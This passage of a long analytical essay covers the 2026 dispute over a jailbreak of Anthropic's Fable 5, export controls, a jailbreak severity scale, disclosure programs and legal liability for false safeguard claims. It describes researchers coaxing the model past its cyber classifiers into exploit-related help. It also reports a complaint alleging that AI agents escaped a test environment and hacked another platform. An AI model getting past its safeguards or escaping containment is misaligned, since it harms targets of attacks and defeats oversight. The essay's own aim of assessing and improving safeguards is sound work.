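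The government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

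Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear which technical or policy changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. Lutnick's announcement, which Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes, cites an evaluation of "diversion risks", which in export law are the risks of a product reaching people who aren't supposed to have it. The announcement therefore doesn't settle whether the original safeguards were good enough.

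### What the Amazon researchers showed

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with known CVEs and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request but eventually helped, and after several manual steps they had scripts for testing whether a repair worked.

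Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. Defenders constantly find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and she considers help with that work the most valuable thing a model can offer them. She also argues that removing the ability would make the model worse at defense. Anthropic chose her as a reader, which may be a reason to discount her verdict a little, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department.

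Anthropic's account changed slightly. On June 12 it described the results as "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention an exploit. On June 30 it wrote that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may be the code that Moussouris described as a test, since testing a repair often means attempting the attack it should stop.

The administration described a much more serious problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. Axios' sources made a narrower claim, that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that posed a national security threat. Neither Moussouris's description nor Anthropic's supports the claim about full abilities.

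Anthropic's comparison also counts against the company, since less capable models matched the results in the report. Dozens of security experts made a similar argument in an open letter to the administration. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

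That last point conflicts with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 as better at this work than any other model. If the experts are right, neither a jailbreak of Fable 5 nor its safeguards matter much. If Anthropic is right, it matters a great deal whether the technique also works on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. A team could test this by collecting such flaws, applying the technique and counting how many Fable 5 finds. Known CVEs and planted flaws that weaker models can also find are unsuitable for that test.

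### Which claims survived

Whether the researchers refuted Anthropic's claim depends on which claim one means.

| Claim about Fable 5 | After the Amazon report |
|---|---|
| Nobody can get past the safeguards | False, but Anthropic had never claimed it |
| The classifiers stop every request they are set to block | False, because the model gave help that they were set to block |
| The classifiers stop exploit development | Disputed, because of the one demonstration |
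| No tester has found a universal jailbreak | Unaffected |
| Jailbreaks are either narrow or very expensive | Still standing, though testers found a narrow one within about two days |
| Fable 5 gives attackers nothing that other public models lack | Supported for the reported flaws, untested on harder ones |
| Fable 5 is "safe for general use" | Too vague to refute |

The dispute over exploit development comes from Anthropic's own categories. Its published list of what the cyber classifiers should block puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use". Yet Anthropic called the Amazon technique minor, meaning that it reached only the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic could reply that a demonstration is harmless if any model could write it, but the category would then depend on what other models can do as well as on the task,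 and readers of the list couldn't tell in advance where a given exploit belongs.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic defended the relative claim that its safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 "comparable to the risks of existing models". The public evidence is consistent with this claim and does not refute what Anthropic had said about universal jailbreaks. But the launch gave the broad impression that the system keeps cyber help away from attackers, and the evidence supports only a narrower version of that.

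The government still had a serious argument. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous for the public without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety reasoned that if people could easily jailbreak those safeguards, Fable 5 could pose the kind of foreseeable risk that might lead a government to intervene with any other technology. When officials heard on a Thursday evening that someone had got past the safeguards, they had no agreed way to tell whether the jailbreak was narrow or universal, and a universal one could have led to damage within days.

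This justifies a short pause better than a long one. Once officials had the report, they could have run the same comparison with other models, as Anthropic did. They also applied the controls to one company, although Jassy had warned about all of them. An official told Axios that other models did not meet the bar set by Mythos, but no one had shown that the reported technique met it either. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions require clear rules and consistent standards.

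The repair made the service worse for legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris pointed out in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense, and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers can meanwhile use open-weight and foreign models. If the reported technique gave attackers nothing new, blocking it made defenders' work harder for almost no gain in security. Anthropic gave a figure for how often the classifier stops the technique but not for how many more harmless requests it flags, so outsiders can't weigh one against the other.

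### What CAISI confirmed

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was well placed to settle the technical question. It tests models under agreements with developers, who often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. NIST, its parent agency, reports that the center has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The center and UK AISI had also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers for the earlier models Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic wrote that the government testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after those models were released.

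In June CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards with and without the new classifier. According to Anthropic, they agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary gives no figures and leaves out how long CAISI tested, what the testers counted as success, and whether they considered the Amazon technique minor. If CAISI did find the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, its view is hard to reconcile with the restrictions that another part of the Commerce Department had imposed.

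CAISI could clear this up by publishing its results, but the Center for AI Safety reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations a few days after the June 2 executive order. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those officials and that CAISI was expected to continue its work internally. The executive order divided model testing among several national security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role.

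Members of both parties objected when CAISI stopped publishing its research. On June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science office to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On August 13 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI's results "are no longer being published". Some findings were still public, and Khanna (2026) quoted from CAISI and UK AISI's July assessment of Kimi K3. In mid-August, Americans could read that their government had found the Chinese model's safeguards ineffective, but they had only Anthropic's summary of the government's verdict on Fable 5's safeguards.

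### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic observed that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. In July it published an early draft of a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

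To find the level, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful parts.
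- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

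The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. But if the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or public it is.

The developer may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, such as output that reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, or a combination with other unrepaired jailbreaks that increases the total risk. The first reason corrects a weakness of simply adding up scores. A technique that uncovers a single disastrous flaw gets no points for breadth, so its total could look modest.

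A jailbreak's rating depends heavily on the first axis, capability gain. In Anthropic's example, finding the Log4Shell flaw would have counted as a large gain in December 2021. The same output now scores zero, so the jailbreak drops to CJS-0 even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

The Amazon report would probably get the same result. If every tool that Fable 5 gave the researchers was already available from other models, the capability gain was zero and no further scoring was necessary. The administration and Anthropic would then have had to argue only about whether other models could do the same, which can be settled by running them. But the scale measures what an attacker gains, so a jailbreak at CJS-0 may still prove that a classifier failed. A developer that reports only serious jailbreaks could leave out early signs of a weakness that later becomes dangerous.

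The discoverability score can change too. If a researcher reports a jailbreak confidentially and someone else posts it online a month later, the level may rise. Like a CVSS score, a CJS level combines separate judgments into one number. For a CJS level, these include how much an attacker gains and how likely attackers are to learn the technique. A reader who sees only a low level can't tell whether the jailbreak is weak or secret. Publishing the four scores and the date of the assessment would solve this.

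A jailbreak's severity level also affects how fast a developer responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Developers grade themselves

In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" of Fable 5.1. That claim is only as reliable as the grading behind it, which Anthropic does itself.

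*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) is by Rich Barton-Cooper, who finds and reports jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers. They argue that developers have a reason to understate the severity of reported jailbreaks, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks. Many developers also grade severity by criteria they don't publish, so a finding that one company treats as an emergency may barely interest another. FAR.AI has good contacts at these companies, yet in its experience they dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

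Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to join in. A public scale makes a dishonest grade easier to challenge, and the floor prevents a developer from lowering an inconvenient total. But the developer can still choose a low score on an axis. The capability gain score matters most because a zero there ends the assessment. That score depends on which other models the developer compares and how hard it tries to get the same result from them.

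A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, so a developer that requires its testers to keep jailbreaks secret can expect lower total scores. That is fair as long as nobody else knows the technique, but criminals don't disclose the jailbreaks they find, and if one team found a jailbreak in a few days, others may well have found it too.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and these decisions would appear in published statistics. The Fable 5 dispute suggests that the expert should also be independent of the government. Anthropic had a commercial interest in a low grade, and officials, who had been quarreling with the company for months, were not neutral either.

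### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A researcher outside these companies may have trouble reporting a jailbreak. Testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and companies' promises of legal protection for security researchers may not cover it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific way to report jailbreaks.

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay bounties for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks, even repaired ones, without its express consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Many jailbreaks also work on other companies' models, but the agreements don't clearly allow the finder to warn those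 companies.

A working jailbreak for biological weapons could help a terrorist as soon as it appeared online, and unlike most software exploits, it may be only text that anyone can paste into a chat window. This is a good reason to keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential, perhaps permanently. It's a much weaker reason to hide that someone found a universal jailbreak in March and the developer repaired it in May. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and report them to governments and other affected developers at any time.

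Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes close to this. Anyone may submit a finding through the bug bounty platform HackerOne without signing an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. But the program pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic made the program so open because the suspension had put the company under pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous than biological ones.

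Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting vulnerabilities. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it directs people to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but neither form has a place to explain the technique or guarantees a response. They also dispute Google's reason, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

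SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Companies may fail to reply because their staff are overworked or because they fear that written records will help someone sue. A researcher who gets no answer has to choose between leaving the jailbreak unrepaired and publishing it to force a repair. Some may sell it instead, a danger Anthropic has cited as a reason to offer well-paid reporting channels.

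### A clearinghouse

Researchers who report a software flaw and get no answer from the maker can turn to CERT/CC, a coordination center that publishes the flaw after a deadline whether or not a fix exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers don't have to cooperate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about jailbreaks, but outsiders can't see how much they use the arrangement.

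Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent third-party clearinghouse to handle the whole process. It would check researchers' identities, accept their reports all year and grade them on a common scale, with outside specialists judging the dangerous answers. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and give the developers a limited time to make repairs. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund that developers finance, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long repairs take.

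Developers seldom publish how long they take to block a jailbreak. A clearinghouse would record when each report arrived and when the fix passed a test, and those figures would be valuable even without details of the jailbreaks.

The proposed clearinghouse would need security at least as good as the developers', because its collection of working jailbreaks for every major model would attract spies and criminals. Funding from developers could also make it reluctant to give severe grades, unless they had to pay the same amount whatever it decided.

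Deciding when a jailbreak has been repaired would also be harder than deciding when a software bug has been fixed. Anthropic's new classifier still let the Amazon technique through in a small fraction of cases, and a slightly different technique might succeed more often. A fixed deadline for publishing prompts could therefore expose users to a danger that the developer can reduce but not remove. Publishing the grade, the dates and the results of a retest would be much less risky.

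In June the government learned of the Amazon report within days of Fable 5's release, so faster notice would not have prevented the suspension. Officials and Anthropic lacked a severity grade from someone they both trusted, and they needed it within about a day. A new clearinghouse would struggle to work that fast on a model it had never seen. CAISI might be able to for models it tests before release, if officials let it publish the grade.

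## Who answers for a false claim

The dispute over Fable 5 ended without a court deciding whether Anthropic's claims about its safeguards were true. A false claim about safeguards can hurt customers who chose the product because of it, investors who bought the company's shares, and people who never dealt with the developer but suffered an attack that its model made possible. The law gives customers and investors several ways to seek a remedy but offers victims of attacks much less, although their losses may be the largest.

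### Three kinds of wrong

A developer may have to answer for saying something false, for failing to take reasonable care, or for selling a defective product. One incident can involve all three, but a plaintiff has to prove different facts for each.

To win a fraud case in the United States, a plaintiff normally has to show that the developer misstated an important fact, knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and caused a loss to someone who relied on it. A hospital that bought access to a model after reading the launch announcement might be able to prove this. If an attacker used the model to shut down a hospital that had never heard of it, that hospital could not, because it hadn't relied on anything the developer said.

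Courts make a few exceptions when a false statement puts people in physical danger. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), the California Supreme Court let a student sue school districts over their letters about a former employee, even though she had never seen the letters. They praised him and left out complaints of sexual misconduct. Her school then hired him, and he allegedly molested her there.

Regulators have an easier task than private plaintiffs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against any statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove intent or injury. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If an advertisement cites tests, the company must have tests that support the claim.

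Vague praise usually doesn't create liability, because courts treat it as "puffery" that no reasonable person relies on. Anthropic's statement that a bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours is specific enough to be false or misleading, but its description of Fable 5 as "made safe for general use" may be too vague.

Negligence concerns what the developer did, regardless of what it said. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable developer, and thereby caused harm. Some American courts judge reasonableness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, which requires a precaution if its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

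In the hypothetical example of the novices' assistant, a jailbreak that halved the three-day delay per request raised the added damage from $56 million to $300 million per year. A repair that restored the full delay would prevent $244 million in damage per year. A developer that refused to spend $20 million on this repair would be negligent. If the repair cost $500 million, the developer could lawfully decline to make it, and the victims would bear the loss.

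Most victims of a cyberattack would face another obstacle, because courts seldom let people recover purely financial losses from a stranger in negligence. A patient injured when a hospital's systems failed would have a better case than a shop that lost a week's sales.

Product liability concerns the condition of the product. Lawyers often call it strict liability because the plaintiff doesn't have to show carelessness. But when the claim is that the design was defective, many American courts ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable, safer design, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry. Courts also haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI proceed so far as it concerned the app's design.

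### What happened to software makers

The closest precedent for a false safeguard claim is a case about DNA sequencing machines that Illumina sold to US agencies between 2016 and 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company falsely represented that the machines' software met cybersecurity standards, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. Illumina settled in 2025 for $9.8 million, and no court found it liable. Erica Lenore, a former director who started the case as a whistleblower, received $1.9 million of that. Illumina denied the allegations and, as SC Media reported, said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty.

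The government didn't allege that anyone had broken into the machines. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* quotes its position that the claims were false regardless of whether a breach occurred. A developer could face the same argument if it told an agency in a contract that its classifiers met a standard when they didn't. The False Claims Act covers only money the government pays, and it requires knowledge, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth.

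SolarWinds published a Security Statement on its website describing practices such as its password policies and access controls. In 2020, hackers widely believed to work for Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into an update of the company's Orion software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023, accusing them of misleading investors, but the company paid the SEC nothing.

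In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) explains that the judge treated the statements in press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery, but let the claims about passwords and access controls in the Security Statement go forward. The SEC later acknowledged that SolarWinds had enforced password complexity and assigned access according to employees' roles. On November 20, 2025, the SEC announced that it was dropping the case permanently "in the exercise of its discretion" (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). SolarWinds had separately agreed in 2022 to pay shareholders $26 million.

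If other courts followed this ruling, a system card would expose a developer to more liability than a launch post, because a card, like the Security Statement, describes particular tests and measures that someone can compare with what the company did. But the ruling came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case, and Tannenbaum and colleagues caution that another court might have decided differently.

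According to the FTC (2020), Zoom told users from at least June 2016 that they could secure all their video meetings with end-to-end encryption. End-to-end encryption means that only the participants can decrypt a meeting, but Zoom held keys that could unlock it. The FTC announced that its final order of January 2021 requires Zoom to run a security program and have an independent assessor review it every two years. Zoom paid no fine, but Bradbury, in *FTC finalizes settlement with Zoom*, reported that each future violation of the order could cost the company up to $43,280. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and the privacy association IAPP noted that the settlement gave injured consumers no remedy. Users did get money from a private class action over this and other complaints, which Zoom settled for $85 million.

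The FTC could check whether Zoom provided "end-to-end encryption" because the term has a technical meaning, which "strong safeguards" lacks. An FTC case about an AI model would be easier if the developer had specified which attackers its safeguards stop and for how long.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates products as well as the statements makers publish about them. From December 11, 2027, makers may sell products with digital elements only "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". A maker that wrongly states that its product is "not affected" by a vulnerability may therefore have broken the law by selling the product, even if it believed the statement. Since September 2026, makers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of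 learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The Act mostly leaves out services that run only on a provider's servers, so it would rarely apply to a hosted model.

### The AI laws in December 2026

| Law | Grounds for liability | Who can bring a case | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, missing reports, or failure to follow the developer's own safety framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
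| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | False statements or missing reports | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the duties for general-purpose models, or misleading information given to the European Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Product Liability Directive, from December 9, 2026 | Injury, or damage to private property or data, from a defective product | Injured individuals | None |

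SB 53 comes closest to a law about safeguard claims. It forbids developers of the largest models to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not misstate whether they follow their published safety frameworks, and only they face the civil penalties. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim is not exempt. Cloudflare's mistaken post about Heartbleed would probably have been exempt, since the company explained its reasoning, admitted its uncertainty and invited people to prove it wrong.

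The definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it includes expert-level help with biological weapons. But it covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that safeguards stop criminals from using a model to write exploits might fall outside the main ban, because the criminals would be directing the work. The attorney general might still be able to use the ban on misstatements about the framework.

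SB 53 also uses a different baseline from Anthropic's. A developer may disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answer by showing that Opus 4.8 or Kimi K2.7 would have given the same one.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A developer that writes its own framework can therefore benefit from unclear wording.

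In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines for misleading information apply to what a developer tells the Commission, so a false public announcement isn't automatically an offense. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, narrows this gap by requiring developers that sign its safety chapter to tell the Commission why they consider a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused.

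The AI Act doesn't provide compensation for people harmed by a model, but the new Product Liability Directive may. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product even when the maker supplies it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the maker presented it. Telling the public that a model is safe raises the level of safety they are entitled to expect, so a bold claim that an American court might dismiss as puffery could count against a developer in Europe.

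If an attacker uses a jailbroken model to disable a hospital and a patient dies, the patient's family could bring a claim under the directive. The hospital could not, because only individuals can claim. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, such as a pensioner's lost savings. The developer would probably argue that its model had only supplied information, which isn't a product under the directive. Courts have not yet decided whether that argument works for code that a model writes on request.

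The directive also lets a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. A developer that has publicly called universal jailbreaks "likely impossible to completely prevent" could hardly claim that they were undiscoverable. It might argue instead that nobody was entitled to expect perfect safeguards after such a warning. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after December 9, so models released in November probably stay under the old rules until their developers substantially change them.

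### Investigations and lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* quotes an agency spokesperson confirming that it was gathering information about possible consumer protection violations. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC could use the documents it receives to compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew.

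On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies, which the agency did not name, also received demands. An investigation isn't a finding of deception. If it leads to a case like Zoom's, the likely result is an order governing future conduct, because the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that the FTC can't use its main route to federal court to recover money for consumers.

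On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The suit is about harm to the chatbot's users, but it could help establish how courts interpret a general assurance that an AI system is safe.

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on November 12. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days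 later. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves. The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property. They can win an injunction or get their own money back, but not damages, so a suit couldn't compensate anyone for an attack.

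The complaint also uses the companies' own warnings against them. Much of its introduction quotes their leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at about 25%. The complaint accepts these warnings as true and argues that the companies knew the danger and had no realistic plan to prevent it. A lawyer who read it might advise a developer to publish fewer warnings.

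### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares have the opposite incentive. Before its stock market debut in November, Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes the prospectus that describes the company to investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if such a statement contains an important falsehood or leaves out a fact needed to make it accurate. They generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them or that they read the document. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't use that defense.

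Anthropic gave investors 93 pages of risk factors, including the danger that "our model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The company also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, which might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It said attackers had already used AI to discover vulnerabilities and generate malware (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

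That last disclosure is legally useful to Anthropic. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already had. If Anthropic knew of a serious bypass of its safeguards and wrote only that they might fail, investors could make the same argument. The general statement about attackers using AI might not defeat that argument.

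Opinions can create liability too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement can mislead if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. A company that wrote "we believe our safeguards are robust" in such a statement could be liable if it left out that its own testers had just broken them.

Anthropic defended its record in public while it was preparing to sell shares. City AM's headline, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, shows how differently a company may speak to investors and to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that even the filing downplayed the danger "quite a lot".

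Section 11 protects only people who bought the shares. Their damages depend on how far the share price fell and can't exceed the shares' offering price. If a false claim about safeguards led to a blackout, shareholders might recover money under this law, but it would not compensate people for losing power.

### Proving that a safeguard failure caused the harm

A victim may know that an attacker used a certain model and still lose in court. The attacker might have succeeded without it, and civil courts usually require the plaintiff to show that the defendant's wrong more likely than not made the difference. If p₁ is the attackers' chance of success with the model and p₀ their chance without it, the share of successful attacks that would not have happened without it is:

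(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In the example of the novices' assistant, p₀ was 0.4%. At three days per request, p₁ was 0.625%, so the assistant accounted for 36% of the successful attacks. At one and a half days, p₁ was 1.6% and its share was 75%. If the victims had only these statistics, the developer would pay nothing in the first case, although its assistant added $56 million in damage per year. In the second, the developer would pay for all $400 million, although the assistant added only $300 million.

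A court could avoid both errors by making the developer pay its share of each loss. For a false safeguard claim, the court should work out that share by comparing the actual system with the one the developer described. If the developer claimed three days and the truth was one and a half, the shortfall would account for (1.6 − 0.625) / 1.6, or 61%, of the successful attacks.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers took during pregnancy recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, even though the women couldn't identify which company had made the drug their mothers took. Courts have rarely extended this rule beyond that drug. A similar approach would suit cases where two public models could each have helped the attacker, because each developer could otherwise avoid liability by blaming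 the other.

Better evidence about a particular attack could replace the statistics. A conversation log might show that the model found a flaw that no other tool could find. But only the developer has these logs, and victims often discover an intrusion long after Anthropic's 30-day retention period has ended. The Product Liability Directive addresses part of this problem. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove.

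### The attacker's share of the blame

Developers can object that a criminal caused the harm. Nobody sues the maker of a crowbar after a burglary, and programmers have published free hacking tools for decades. If companies were liable for what criminals did with their general-purpose tools, few would make them.

Someone other than the attacker may also be responsible for the harm. A hotel that leaves its locks broken may have to pay a guest whom an intruder assaults. Under a long-standing rule of American tort law, a crime doesn't excuse someone who neglected a precaution meant to prevent it. A safeguard's only purpose is to stop misuse. Under a similar rule in the new EU directive, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the victim.

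Attackers are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so a rule that held only them responsible would leave most victims with nothing. The crowbar comparison does support two limits on a developer's liability. A developer shouldn't pay for help that was just as easily available elsewhere, and victims who neglected their own defenses should bear part of the loss. For example, a company that ignored a patch for six months can't reasonably expect the developer of the model that found the vulnerability to cover the whole loss.

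### Rewards for vagueness and missing records

If the law punishes only false statements, a developer is safest making no statement that could be false. The SolarWinds ruling illustrates this problem. The court allowed claims over the company's specific description of its password policy to proceed, but dismissed claims over looser assurances in blog posts. Similarly, a developer that publishes testing hours, success rates and known weaknesses gives a future plaintiff more statements to challenge than one that writes "industry-leading protection".

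The law should make disclosure compulsory and penalize silence as well as false claims. SB 53 already does this in part by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to say which attackers the safeguards can stop or how much effort it would take to get past them. Requiring these details would make vagueness less advantageous, provided that omitting one carried the same penalty as misstating it.

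Holding companies liable for claims they know are false creates another bad incentive, since a company can avoid looking for flaws or keep no written record of them. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the case would discourage security chiefs from documenting vulnerabilities. An AI developer might likewise test less, discuss jailbreaks only by phone or leave researchers' emails unanswered.

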